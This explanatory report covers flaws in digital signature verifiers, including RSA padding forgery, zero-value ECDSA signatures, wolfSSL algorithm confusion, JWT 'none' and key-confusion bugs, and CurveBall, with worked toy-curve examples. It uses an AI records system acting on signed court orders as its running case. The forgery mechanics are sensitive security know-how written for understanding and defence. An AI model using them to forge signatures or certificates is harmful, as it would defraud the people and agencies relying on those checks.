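# Flaws in signature verification software, and what they mean for AI systems that act on signed orders

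## What a signature check does and what "valid" means

A digital signature is a string of bits that a signer computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. Banks, governments and software companies use digital signatures to show who issued an electronic document and to detect any later change to it. In this report, the verifier is the program or library that decides whether a signature is valid, and the calling program is the software that calls the verifier and acts on the result. Calling programs now include AI systems, which can receive an instruction, have its signature checked and carry it out before anyone has seen it.

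A verifier can give the wrong result even when the underlying cryptography is sound. For example, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in January 2020 let Windows accept certificates from forgers who did not have a trusted authority's key.

### Keys, digests and signatures

Every signer has a private key, which is kept secret and produces signatures, and a public key, which anyone may have and which is used only to check them. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, approves the RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA families of signature algorithms.

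In RSA and ECDSA the arithmetic works on a digest of the document. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, and that output is the digest. Two properties make the digest a safe stand-in for the document: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. (EdDSA takes in the whole document and does its hashing internally.)

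In the simplest form of RSA, the signer picks two prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses two exponents, e and d, that undo each other. The public key is (n, e) and the private key is (n, d). To sign a digest m, the signer computes s = m^d mod n, the remainder after dividing m^d by n. To check the signature, the verifier computes s^e mod n and compares the result with a digest it computes itself from the document.

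With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33, and the exponents e = 3 and d = 7 work. A digest of 4 gives the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the verifier computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches. If someone alters the document so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4, so the check fails. Anyone can factor 33 and work out d, but NIST requires an n of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-made n of that size on today's computers. Real schemes also put the digest into a fixed layout before raising it to the power d.

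### Certificates and trusted roots

The arithmetic in a signature check links a document to a key but doesn't establish who owns the key. Anyone with a working key pair can therefore forge a signature by lying about who signed. NIST gives the example of someone who signs a message and claims that the signer was the President of the United States.

A certificate closes this gap. It is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a public key belongs to a named person, office or machine. The usual format on the internet is X.509, which Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) set out in detail in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*. Because the authority's signature protects the contents, a certificate can be sent over an untrusted network and kept in unsecured storage.

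But the verifier needs the authority's public key to check the authority's signature, and that key may itself come in a certificate from another authority. The result is a certificate chain, a sequence of certificates, each signed with the key in the next, that links the signer's key to a trusted root. A trusted root is a certificate or key that the verifier accepts without further proof. Cooper and colleagues explain that chains are necessary because a user's software starts with only a limited number of trusted authority keys.

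A chain is valid only if the issuer named in each certificate is the holder of the next one, the trusted root issued the last, and every certificate was valid at the time in question. The full procedure adds rules about what each certificate permits its holder to do, but it does not test the root. Cooper and colleagues call the choice of root "a matter of policy", which means that it is up to whoever configures the verifier.

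### A court order in five steps

Suppose an agency has put an AI system in charge of its records, which the system files, provides on request and can release. The system receives a court order directing the agency to release a sealed personnel file to a named lawyer. The clerk's office signed the order with its private key. The order comes with the office's certificate and that of the judicial authority that certified the office. The agency has installed the judiciary's top-level certificate as a trusted root. The AI system has a tool that sends the order to a verifier and returns the result.

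The example is more advanced than American practice. For *WarrInt*, Ukani, Greer and colleagues interviewed federal judges, clerks, prosecutors and agents and found that judges sign search warrants in ink or place an image of a signature on a PDF. The federal courts have no certificate infrastructure for signing such orders. Forgers take advantage of this. In September 2023, Verizon received a fraudulent search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. A 2019 CBS News investigation, described in CyberScoop's *Wyden bill would require digital signatures for sensitive court orders*, found 60 documents with forged judicial signatures among requests to Google to remove content. To address the problem, three senators introduced a bill in July 2021 that would have required digital signatures on certain court orders. The last action listed in ProPublica's *Digital Authenticity for Court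 Orders Act of 2021* (2021) is the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

With the signing arrangements in place, the order passes through five steps.

1. The verifier reads the document and the certificates. What arrives is a run of bytes, and the verifier has to turn it into parts: the text of the order, the signature value, the certificates, and within each certificate the names, dates, keys and permissions.

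2. The verifier finds the signed part. A signature need not cover everything in a file. ETSI (2021), the European telecommunications standards body, allows signers to sign only certain parts of a document in a draft of its standard for creating and validating signatures, and it also allows a signature to carry extra attributes that the signer never signed. The verifier has to settle which bytes the clerk's office put its key to.

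3. The verifier checks the signature value. It computes the digest of the signed bytes, runs the arithmetic with the public key from the clerk's certificate, and compares.

4. The verifier links the key to a trusted root. It follows the chain from the clerk's office to the judiciary's root and checks the signature, names, dates and permissions at each link. It may also ask whether an authority has revoked any of the certificates, that is, withdrawn them before their expiry date.

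5. The verifier returns a result to the calling program. Here that is the AI system's tool, and the AI system then releases the file or does not.

NIST calls the arithmetic in step 3 "verification" and the arithmetic plus the assurances about identity and key "validation". The difference matters to programmers because a library function named "verify" may do only the arithmetic and leave the rest to the caller.

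The result in step 5 can also be more than a yes or a no. ETSI's draft has three answers: TOTAL-PASSED, TOTAL-FAILED and INDETERMINATE, the last for cases where the checks cannot settle the matter. An order that the court signed under a certificate that has since expired may fall there if nothing in the file proves when the court signed it. ETSI advises calling programs on how to regard each answer but does not stipulate what they must do with it. (The European Union's rules, in EUR-Lex's *List of reference standards and specifications for qualified validation services*, cite a later edition of the standard, from June 2024.)

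### What the answer establishes

If every step works, "valid" means that someone used the private key matching the certified public key to sign exactly these bytes. It also means that an authority under a root the agency chose has vouched that the key belongs to the clerk's office.

A valid signature does not show that the judge had the power to order the release, that the release is wise, or that the court has not since withdrawn the order. ETSI attaches a note to its positive result saying that a technically valid signature is not necessarily useful for a particular purpose. A valid signature also does not show that the clerk's office made it, because a thief who has copied the private key can produce signatures that pass all the same tests.

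Some bad orders carry genuine signatures. Ukani and colleagues say their system is not meant to stop police officers who obtain an order by submitting a fraudulent request to a judge, or judges and clerks who misuse their office. A signature check cannot catch either group, because the court really did sign the order.

NIST warns that an "invalid" result shows only that the signature does not verify for that data with that key and format, and that nobody can infer from it whether the data is correct. For example, clerks routinely add case numbers and stamps to federal warrants after the judge has signed. A signature over the whole document would then correctly fail verification on many lawful warrants, because the bytes had changed.

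A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when it reports a forged or altered document as validly signed; in the example, a stranger obtains a personnel file. A false rejection occurs when it reports a genuine signed document as invalid, and a lawful order is not carried out. Security researchers focus mostly on false acceptances, but false rejections also do harm, and staff who see them often may get used to overriding the verifier.

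### Why the mathematics does not cover the program

The approved algorithms are designed so that an adversary without the court's private key cannot feasibly compute a signature value that satisfies the equation for an order the court never signed, even with the court's public key and any number of orders it has signed. This mathematical claim rests on problems, such as factoring, that mathematicians believe to be hard. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to resist a large quantum computer, and it has specified newer schemes such as SLH-DSA, which builds signatures from hash functions.

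An attacker who wants the personnel file faces an easier problem than the one the mathematicians studied, because he only needs to make the verifier return "valid" for his file, by any means. The verifier might compute the digest of one part of the file while the AI system reads another, or it might take the public key from the wrong place. In either case the equation holds for a forged order, and the attacker didn't have to factor a number. The guarantee of unforgeability applies only to step 3, and only if the program performs the arithmetic exactly as specified, on a mathematically sound key. NIST notes that if the public key is malformed, parties other than its owner may be able to generate signatures that pass.

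NIST's definition of a digital signature includes the condition "when properly implemented", and the standard warns that conformance does not make an implementation secure, and that a conforming product does not secure the system around it. Cooper and colleagues allow programmers to check certificate chains by any procedure that derives the correct result. That freedom is sensible because products differ, but it means that each verifier is engineered separately and can have its own errors.

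### Verifier flaws and other ways a signature misleads

A bad order can get through even when the verifier has no flaw. One way to check for a flaw is to consider what a perfect verifier would have done with the same file, trusted roots and settings. If it would have rejected the order, the real verifier has a flaw that its maker can repair. Otherwise, the problem is elsewhere and a software patch will not help.

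Theft of the private key is the clearest example of the second sort. The remedy is revocation, which takes time to reach verifiers. Cooper and colleagues note that when authorities publish lists of revoked certificates at intervals, a revocation may take an hour, a day or a week to reach every verifier, depending on how often new lists appear. Online status checks can shorten the delay, but they cannot undo a release that has already happened.

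Keys can also be weak from the moment they are generated. An RSA private key is secret only if its two primes are, so NIST requires signers to generate them with an approved random generator and to destroy or protect the seeds. ECDSA also needs a fresh secret number for every signature, and anyone who learns one of those numbers can compute the private key from the signature. A verifier can reject a malformed public key, but it will seldom detect that a well-formed one was generated from predictable numbers.

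Mistaken issuance happens when a certification authority certifies the wrong party. An impostor who convinces the authority's staff that he is the clerk of the court receives a certificate with the court's name and his own key, and every order he signs will pass the signature check. NIST describes a variant in which the authority does not make applicants prove that they hold the private key, so someone may get his own name bound to another party's public key and then claim that party's signed messages as his own. Establishing identity is hard. For example, the United States has more than 1.2 million sworn police officers and no central list of them, according to Ukani and colleagues, so each company that registers officers for its online request portal relies on its own rules of thumb, such as whether the email address belongs to a known police domain.

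The boundary between these cases and verifier flaws is not always clear. A verifier that doesn't check for revocation will keep accepting signatures made with a stolen key after the authority has announced the theft. This is a flaw in the verifier if it skipped the check when the agency had turned it on, but a poor choice by the agency if it had turned the check off.

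## Missing range, padding and algorithm checks in the signature arithmetic

In step 3 of the court-order example, the mathematical guarantee depends on small tests in addition to the main equation, such as whether a number lies in the allowed range. A verifier that lacks one of these tests still works on every genuine signature, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the flaw. But it also accepts as signatures certain values that anyone can compute from the public key.

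A forger who can exploit missing checks in the signature arithmetic can forge certificates as well as orders, because every certificate in a chain also carries a signature. He can make a certificate that ties his own key to the clerk's office, then sign as many orders as he likes with that key.

### RSA padding and the exponent 3

The small RSA example above raised a bare digest to the power d. In practice, signers first place the digest in a block as long as the modulus n. In the older of the two standard layouts, PKCS #1 version 1.5, the block looks like this:

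00 01 FF FF … FF 00 | hash identifier | digest

Each pair of characters is one byte. The FF bytes are padding, with exactly enough of them to put the digest at the right-hand end. The hash identifier names the hash function and is written in ASN.1, a general notation for structured data that certificates also use. The verifier raises the signature to the power e to recover this block, then compares the digest inside with its own.

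In 2006, some verifiers read this block from left to right. They skipped the padding, read the identifier and the length of the digest, took that many bytes and stopped, without checking that the digest was the last thing in the block. Finney (2006) reported from a cryptography conference, in *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error*, that Daniel Bleichenbacher had shown how this one omission let anyone forge signatures under a public key with the exponent 3.

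With e = 3, the verifier cubes the signature and takes the remainder modulo n. Finding cube roots modulo n is infeasible without the private key. But if the cube is smaller than n, the remainder is the cube itself, and a forger needs only an ordinary cube root, which is easy to compute. This approach normally fails because the correct block is almost never a perfect cube.

Suppose the signature's cube must equal 2,000,000. No whole number works, since 125³ is 1,953,125 and 126³ is 2,000,376. But if the verifier ignores the last three digits, 126 passes.

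The ignored bytes after the digest correspond to those last three digits. Bleichenbacher's example used a 3,072-bit key and left 2,072 bits free to the right of the digest. Perfect cubes of that size are about 2^2040 apart, so billions of them fall within the range the free bits allow. Finney thought the forgery was almost easy enough to do with pencil and paper, apart from computing the digest.

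The trick fails with the exponent 65,537, the usual choice today. Even 2 raised to that power is far larger than a 3,072-bit modulus, so the remainder no longer equals the power and taking an ordinary root no longer works.

The flaw mattered because certification authorities still used exponent-3 keys. *RSA Signature Forgery (CVE-2006-4339)* (2006), an advisory from the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL, warned that all software using the library to verify X.509 certificates was potentially vulnerable. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) Google staff had tested this by forging several certificates. A web browser trusts many authorities, so a forger can pick any with a suitable key. The agency in the court-order example has installed only the judiciary's root, so it would have been exposed only if the judiciary or an authority below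 it used the exponent 3.

### Spare bytes in other places

Rejecting bytes after the digest closed only one gap. Mozilla's cryptographic library, NSS, had the same flaw in 2006, and according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2006-4340* (2006), Mozilla announced two months later that its first repair had been incomplete. The hash identifier also has an optional, normally empty parameter field. *A Decade After Bleichenbacher ’06, RSA Signature Forgery* describes old versions of the OpenSSL and GnuTLS libraries that did not properly check this field, so a forger could fill it with any bytes he chose. The cube then has to match at both ends, which is harder but still possible if the unchecked stretch is long enough.

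In September 2014, the problem returned in NSS, a library used by Firefox and by Chrome on most platforms. Mozilla's *RSA Signature Forgery in NSS* (2014) rated it critical and listed all versions of the library as affected.

This time the spare bytes were in a length field. Every ASN.1 item includes its own length, and a long length can take up several bytes. ImperialViolet's *PKCS#1 signature validation* (2014), a blog post by the engineer Adam Langley, explains that the NSS parser read these bytes in order into a variable that could hold only four or eight of them, so any extra bytes pushed out the earliest ones. A forger could write a very long length field, put the correct value in its last few bytes, and choose the rest freely. SecurityWeek reported that Intel Security, which had found the flaw independently, called it BERserk after the Basic Encoding Rules (BER) that allow such long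 fields. CERT/CC's *Mozilla Network Security Services (NSS) fails to properly verify RSA signatures* (2014) confirms that the forgery again needed a key with a low exponent such as 3.

The Python library python-rsa had another version of the flaw because it did not check that every padding byte was FF. Valsorda, who reported this in *Bleichenbacher'06 signature forgery in python-rsa*, noted that the keys the library generated had the exponent 65,537 and were safe. However, users could also import unsafe keys.

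All these verifiers parsed a block written by the forger and used its contents to decide which bytes to check. This was unnecessary, because the key length, hash function and digest determine every byte of the correct block, and a verifier has all three before it looks at the signature. It can build the correct block itself and compare it with the one recovered from the signature. ImperialViolet recommends this method, which works against all the variants above because it checks every byte.

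The method wasn't new either. When OpenSSL later adopted it, Benjamin pointed out in *Implement RSASSA-PKCS1-v1_5 as specified* that the RSA standard already told verifiers to encode and compare, which implies that only one encoding is legal. Finney believed that the encryption program GnuPG had escaped the 2006 attack because it compared the identifier and digest with a fixed expected string.

Strict comparison can reject genuine signatures. For years the standards were unclear about whether signers should write an empty parameter field or leave it out, so genuine signatures may exist in both forms. After 2014, NSS built the expected block in both forms and accepted an exact match with either. This is a sensible compromise because it gives a forger no bytes to choose freely.

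### The ECDSA equation on a small curve

An ECDSA signature has no padded block. It is a pair of numbers, r and s, and the verifier uses them to do arithmetic with points on a curve. A toy curve is enough to show the whole calculation:

y² = x³ + 2x + 2 (modulo 17)

Its points are the pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 16 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by 17. One is G = (5, 1), because 1² = 1 and 5³ + 2·5 + 2 = 137, which also leaves a remainder of 1.

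A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give another point on the curve. Adding G to itself gives 2G = (6, 3), adding G again gives 3G = (10, 6), and so on through 7G = (0, 6). At 19G the sequence reaches the "point at infinity", which has no coordinates and behaves like zero, since adding it to a point leaves that point unchanged. The sequence then starts again, so 20G is G. The number 19 is called the order of G.

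The signer's private key is a number, here 7, and the public key is the point Q = 7G = (0, 6). This curve is small enough that anyone can find the private key by adding G repeatedly until the sum is Q. A typical real curve has an order of about 10^77, and nobody has published a feasible way to compute the private key from Q.

To check a signature (r, s) on a digest h, the verifier does the following:

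1. It confirms that r and s both lie between 1 and 18, that is, between 1 and the order minus 1.
2. It finds the inverse of s, written s⁻¹, which is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by s and divided by 19.
3. It computes the point P = (h·s⁻¹)G + (r·s⁻¹)Q, reducing both multipliers modulo 19.
4. It accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of P, reduced modulo 19, equals r.

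To sign a digest of 5, the holder of the private key picks a fresh secret number, say 2, takes r = 6 from the x-coordinate of 2G, and computes s = (5 + 7·6)/2 modulo 19, which is 14. The verifier finds that the inverse of 14 is 15, because 14·15 = 210 = 11·19 + 1. The two multipliers are 5·15 and 6·15, which reduce to 18 and 14, so P = 18G + 14Q. Readers who know that Q is 7G can see that this is 116G, which is the same as 2G = (6, 3). Its x-coordinate is 6, which matches r, so the signature is valid.

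If someone changes the document so that its digest is 4, the first multiplier drops to 3. The point becomes 3G + 14Q = (16, 13), and the check fails.

The G term ties the signature to the document through h, and the Q term ties it to the signer's key. The ECDSA failures described next happened because a program let one or both terms drop out of the equation.

### Signatures made of zeros

Without step 1, the check can accept a forged signature. Zero has no inverse, so s = 0 should stop the calculation at step 2, but whether it does depends on how the program computes inverses. A common method is to raise s to the power of the order minus two. On the toy curve that is s^17, which gives the right inverse for every s from 1 to 18 but returns 0 for s = 0 without raising an error. Both multipliers in step 3 are then 0, so P is the point at infinity for any document and any signer. If the program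 stores the missing x-coordinate as 0, a signature with r = 0 passes step 4.

Java had this flaw, catalogued as CVE-2022-21449. Feisty Duck's *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* traces it to Java 15, in which a new implementation written in Java replaced an older one in C++ and lacked the required check for zeros. According to Tenable's *Java Psychic Signatures* (2022), vulnerable versions accept a forged signature for any message and any public key. JFrog's *CVE-2022-21449 "Psychic Signatures"* lists encrypted web connections and login tokens among the affected uses. Neil Madden, who found the flaw and jokingly named it "psychic signatures", later noted that other values besides a pair of zeros also got through. Blocking only that pair therefore does not replace the range check.

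Oracle repaired Java in April 2022. Four years later, a similar omission came to light in wolfSSL, a compact cryptographic library written in C. The flaw, CVE-2026-5466, was not in its ordinary ECDSA code but in a relative called ECCSI, in which the verifier works out the signer's public key from the signer's identity and an extra point that comes with the signature. Anthropic's *Universal ECCSI signature forgery in wolfSSL wc_VerifyEccsiHash* sets out the mechanism. In simplified form, the ECCSI verifier computes

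J = s·(hG + rY)

where Y is the public key it has worked out, and accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of J equals r. Here the verifier multiplies by s, so there is no inverse to worry about, and s = 0 sends J straight to the point at infinity. With r = 0 the comparison then succeeds for any message and any identity. Before the repair, wolfSSL checked the length of the signature and whether the extra point lay on the curve, but it never checked r or s. Its ordinary ECDSA code already contained the missing range test.

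Anthropic, an AI company, found this flaw by having its Claude model analyse the source code, and reported that nobody had yet reproduced the forgery by running the program. The evidence is still strong, because the result follows directly from the equation, and wolfSSL's developers rated the flaw high and added the range checks, along with a test that rejects the point at infinity. The flaw has a narrower reach than the Java one because it affects only programs that include the optional ECCSI code and pass it signatures from outsiders.

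### An empty digest in wolfSSL

The same wolfSSL release, version 5.9.1 of 8 April 2026, fixed a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-5194. Here the forged r and s lie within the permitted range, so the range check does not catch them. The term containing the document disappeared from the equation.

A certificate has a field naming the algorithm that the issuing authority used to sign it. In a genuine certificate, this algorithm matches the type of the authority's key, which the verifier holds or has already checked. According to Anthropic's *Universal ECDSA certificate forgery for arbitrary hosts*, wolfSSL chose the hash step from the field in the incoming certificate and the signature equation from the type of the authority's key, but never checked that the two matched.

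A forger could exploit the gap with a certificate that named EdDSA as its signature algorithm but listed an authority with an ECDSA key as its issuer. Because EdDSA does its own hashing, wolfSSL's separate hash step correctly did nothing, leaving a digest of length zero. The library then chose its verification routine by the authority's key type, so it passed the empty digest to the ECDSA routine. That routine rejected digests that were too long but had no minimum length, and it treated the empty one as the number 0.

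With h = 0, the first multiplier in the ECDSA equation is 0 and the term with G vanishes. The verifier is left with P = (r·s⁻¹)Q, which depends only on r, s and the authority's public key Q, which anyone can obtain. The contents of the certificate no longer affect the result.

On the toy curve, the pair r = 6, s = 2 passes this reduced check. The inverse of 2 is 10, and 6·10 reduces to 3, so P = 3Q. This point is 21G = 2G = (6, 3), and its x-coordinate matches r. Finding the pair doesn't require the private key, because 3Q can be computed by adding the public point Q to itself.

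Now restore the hash step and suppose that the certificate's real digest is 5. The first multiplier becomes 5·10, which reduces to 12, and P = 12G + 3Q = (9, 1). Since 9 is not 6, the same pair fails. (With only 19 multiples of G to go round, one other digest, 11, would let the pair through by accident. On a real curve the chance of such an accident is negligible.)

The fault lies in the verifier's hashing, not in ECDSA. Anyone can work out a pair that fits a digest of 0, but this is harmless when the verifier hashes properly, because nobody can feasibly find a document with that digest. The flawed verifier used 0 as the digest of every document. In the court-order example, the forger could write a certificate for the clerk's office containing his own key, and a vulnerable verifier would link it to the judiciary's root if the judiciary signed with ECDSA.

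In the official CVE record, wolfSSL (2026) describes the flaw as "reduced security" for ECDSA certificates if the authority's public key is known, while Anthropic calls it universal forgery against any host. Anthropic's wording seems more accurate. Authorities publish their public keys, and every verifier that trusts a root holds a copy, so wolfSSL's condition is nearly always met. wolfSSL itself scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The exact scope is also unclear. The CVE record mentions only ECDSA, but wolfSSL's release notes, which Solar Designer (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, identify several other signature algorithms that accepted undersized digests.

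According to the CVE record, the flaw affects only copies of wolfSSL built with EdDSA or the newer algorithm ML-DSA enabled alongside ECDSA. In April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record that listed no known exploitation.

Anthropic suggested two repairs. The verifier should add the missing comparison and reject a certificate whose algorithm field does not fit the type of the authority's key. The ECDSA routine should also reject any empty digest, which would have stopped this forgery on its own and would protect against any undiscovered ways of producing an empty digest.

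The certificate format did not prevent this. Under the rules that Cooper and colleagues set out, a certificate names its signature algorithm twice, once inside the signed part and once outside, and the two names must match. A forger writes both, so he can make them match. The verifier should have compared the named algorithm with the authority's key, the only thing the forger could not control.

### Tokens that name their own algorithm

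JSON Web Tokens have had the same error for more than a decade. A JSON Web Token is a short signed message that websites and other online services use to record who a user is and what they may do. It has a header, a payload and a signature, and the header names the algorithm in a field called "alg". *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* (McLean, 2015) reported that many libraries shared the same two flaws, both caused by trusting the "alg" field.

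The first involves the algorithm value "none", which the format allows for tokens that have no signature because something else protects them. Spilman (2015), in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries*, describes how a calling program would give the library a token and a key and ask it to check the signature. If the token's header named "none" as the algorithm, the library would report the unsigned token as valid without using the key.

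The second flaw is confusion between kinds of key. Besides public-key signatures such as RSA, the format supports HMAC, a keyed checksum for which both sides hold the same secret. *Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens* (Tervoort, 2023) explains that anyone who can check an HMAC token can also create one, which is not true of an RSA token.

Suppose a service gives its library the issuer's public key to check RSA tokens. If a forger's token specifies HMAC as its algorithm, a library that doesn't check the algorithm uses the bytes of the public key as the shared secret. The forger also has the public key, so he can compute a matching checksum.

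A bug report from that period, *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token*, proposed that the calling program should pass the expected algorithm to the verifier along with the key. The underlying rule, which also applies to wolfSSL's certificates, is that whoever writes a message must not choose how the verifier checks it. A message may still name its algorithm, which is useful when a service accepts several, but the verifier has to compare that name with something the sender does not control. The RSA padding flaws broke the rule less obviously, since length fields written by the forger determined which bytes the verifier skipped. The zero-value flaws don't really fit the rule, because they came from a missing test on the numbers themselves. A verifier that fixed its algorithm in advance would still have accepted the zeros.

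Programmers have known about the token flaws since 2015, yet both turned up again in 2026. In January, OSV's *GHSA-88q6-jcjg-hvmw* (2026) recorded that jose-swift, a library for Apple's Swift language, accepted any token whose header named "none". Docker's *CVE-2026-28802* describes a user who upgraded Authlib, a Python library, from version 1.5.2 to 1.6.0 without changing the application's code. The user found that the new version accepted forged "none" tokens with empty signatures, which the old version had rejected.

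LibJWT, a C library, had a form of key confusion that resembles the wolfSSL flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44699* (2026), it accepted an RSA key for an HMAC token if the key lacked an optional label naming its intended algorithm. Many real keys have no such label. *Fix algorithm confusion that allows JWT forgery*, the developers' note on the repair, explains that LibJWT stored RSA keys and HMAC secrets in the same area of memory. When given an RSA key, the HMAC code read the secret's length as zero and computed the checksum with an empty secret, which anyone can do. The repair ties each algorithm to the actual type of the key, whether or not the key has a label. The flaw affected only programs that chose the algorithm from the token's header.

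A list of permitted algorithms from the calling program is not always enough either. PyJWT, a Python library, takes such a list, but GCVE's *GHSA-XGMM-8J9V-C9WX* (2026) describes how a forger could still use the issuer's public key as an HMAC secret. The attack required a list containing both HMAC and public-key algorithms, and a program that supplied the key as raw text in one particular format. The advisory rates the attack as difficult because both choices go against PyJWT's documentation. The security company ZeroPath found that PyJWT's 2022 fix for the same confusion recognised public keys in only two other formats. With a mixed list, the sender still chooses which permitted algorithm the verifier applies to a key. The calling program can prevent this by storing one permitted algorithm with each key.

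## Matching a certificate to a trusted root

In step 4 of the court-order example, the verifier follows the chain from the clerk's office to the judiciary's root. The agency installed its own copy of that root, but the sender of an order can also include a root certificate in the file. The verifier must then check whether the root in the file is the one the agency installed. If it gets this check wrong, a forger can supply his own root, and every signature below it will be mathematically correct.

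Windows had this flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2020-0601 and known as CurveBall. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found it and reported it to Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 January 2020. The NSA issued a public warning the same day, which Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, January 2020 Edition* (2020) called unprecedented.

### Named curves and explicit parameters

To check an ECDSA signature, a verifier needs the signer's public key and the parameters of the curve, which are the equation, the prime modulus, the generator G (the point from which all the multiples start) and the order of G.

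Trend Micro's *A Technical Analysis of CurveBall (CVE-2020-0601)* describes two ways a certificate can supply these parameters. The certificate can identify a "named curve", whose parameters appear in a public standard, or it can list every parameter. The second form, called explicit parameters, lets whoever writes the certificate choose the generator.

The private key is the number of copies of the generator that add up to the public key, so a different generator means a different private key for the same public key.

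Suppose the judiciary's root uses the toy curve from the previous section, with generator (5, 1), private key 7 and public key Q = (0, 6). An impostor wants a certificate with the same public key but doesn't know the private key. He writes his own root certificate with (16, 4) as the generator. Doubling (16, 4) gives (0, 6), so under his parameters the private key for Q is 2.

He picked the 2 first and worked backwards to the point that gives Q when doubled, so he didn't have to search for the number. This is easy on a real curve too, since it uses only the public key and the known order. He never needs the judiciary's real private key, which remains infeasible to find.

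The impostor can now sign a certificate that ties the name of the clerk's office to a key he controls. If the digest of that certificate is 5, he can use his key 2, his generator and a fresh secret number, also 5, to get the signature r = 13, s = 10. A verifier that checks this signature finds that the inverse of 10 is 2, and gets the multipliers 10 and 7. The result then depends on which generator it uses:

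- With the impostor's generator, P = 10·(16, 4) + 7·(0, 6) = (13, 7). The x-coordinate matches r, so the verifier accepts the signature.
- With the real generator, P = 10·(5, 1) + 7·(0, 6) = (6, 3). Since 6 is not 13, the verifier rejects it.

### How Windows checked the chain

The flaw was in CryptoAPI, the part of Windows that checks certificates on behalf of other programs. Trend Micro compared the code before and after the patch and traced what happened when PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, connected to a website. Other programs probably follow much the same path. In simplified form, the unpatched code worked like this:

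1. Windows put the certificates it had received into a temporary store, separate from the one holding its trusted roots.
2. It started from the end certificate, which is the one belonging to the website or signer, and looked for a certificate with the issuer's name. It found the root that the sender had supplied.
3. It checked the supplied root's signature on itself, using the key and curve parameters in that same root.
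4. It checked the signature on the end certificate, again using the supplied root's key and parameters.
5. It took a hash of the supplied root's public key and looked among its trusted roots for one whose public key had the same hash.
6. When it found one, it treated the supplied root as trusted. It did not check any signature with the trusted root's own parameters.

The impostor passes steps 3 and 4 because he holds the private key that fits his parameters. He passes step 5 because his public key is identical to the real one, byte for byte. Windows then checked dates and revocation, but not the parameters, and reported the chain to the calling program as valid. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting the Windows CryptoAPI Vulnerability* (2020) also attributes the flaw to Windows not properly checking that the curve parameters in a supplied root matched the ones Microsoft had on record.

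McAfee's *What CVE-2020-0601 Teaches Us About Microsoft’s TLS Certificate Verification Process* points out that the signature arithmetic itself was correct. McAfee's researchers had made a test forgery that imitated a root of the certification authority Sectigo, and at first they assumed that Windows was checking their website certificate against the real Sectigo root. They then clicked further in the Windows certificate viewer and saw that it listed the issuer as "EVIL CA", the name they had given their forged root.

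The flaw was that the hash in step 5 left out the parameters. The hash function was MD5, which cryptographers no longer consider secure, but its weakness played no part in the flaw. The two public keys were the same, so any hash function would have given the same digest for both.

With RSA, step 5 would have been a reasonable test. An RSA public key contains every number the verifier needs, so two certificates with the same public key must also have the same private key. An elliptic-curve certificate stores the parameters in a separate field next to the public key. A programmer thinking of RSA could easily have assumed that comparing public keys was enough.

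### What the patch compares

According to Trend Micro, the patched code compares both the public key and the parameters of the trusted root with those of the certificate that Windows used to check the end certificate's signature. If they differ, Windows checks the signature again with the trusted root's key and parameters. On the toy curve, the comparison would find (16, 4) where the trusted root has (5, 1). The second check would then give the point (6, 3), and Windows would reject the forgery. With the patch, Windows also writes to its event log when it detects a possible attempt to use the flaw.

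The second signature check helps avoid false rejections. A harmless copy of a root might spell out the parameters of a standard curve while the installed copy only names the curve. The two fields would differ even though the curve is the same, but the signature would pass the second check.

Microsoft could also have made Windows refuse explicit parameters altogether. RFC 3279, the internet standard that Trend Micro cites, permits both named curves and explicit parameters. RFC 5480, which updated it in 2009, allows only named curves in internet certificates. A verifier that enforced this rule would have rejected the impostor's root as soon as it read the parameters.

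Dormann (2020) notes in *Microsoft Windows CryptoAPI fails to properly validate ECC certificate chains* that Windows 8.1 and earlier did not support keys with explicit parameters and therefore never trusted certificates containing them. The flaw affected Windows 10, Windows Server 2016 and Windows Server 2019, which did support these keys.

NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020) gives administrators a more lenient rule for spotting forgeries. A certificate is harmless if it names its curve or if its explicit parameters fully match a standard curve. It is suspicious if the parameters match only in part, especially if it also contains the public key of a trusted certificate. The impostor's root on the toy curve is suspicious under this rule because everything except the generator is genuine. The rule works well for searching old network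 traffic, but for a verifier it is simpler to refuse all explicit parameters, and doing so leaves less room for error. The verifier would then also reject genuine certificates from any authority that still writes its curve out in full.

### Who was exposed, and what is known about attacks

The flaw reached well beyond Microsoft's own programs. Dormann warns that it could cause errors in any software that relied on the Windows function CertGetCertificateChain to decide whether a certificate led to a trusted root. The NSA lists encrypted web connections, signed files and emails, and signed programs as examples of what was at risk.

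In the court-order example, the agency could have accepted a forged order if its verifier used this Windows function and the judiciary's root had an elliptic-curve key. Guarding the private key would not have prevented the forgery, since the forger needs only the public one. The danger would have been greater if the verifier accepted any root that Windows trusts. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, found it trivial to make a spoofed certificate from the certificate of any existing authority that used elliptic curves.

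The NSA called the flaw severe and said that rapid patching was the only known remedy, while Microsoft rated it "important", its second-highest level. Axios' *Microsoft patches big Windows flaw discovered by NSA* (2020) explains that Microsoft kept its top rating, "critical", for flaws that an attacker can exploit without any action by a user. This distinction makes sense when a person has to open a file or visit a website, but it offers little reassurance when a program opens and checks incoming documents by itself, as the agency's AI system does.

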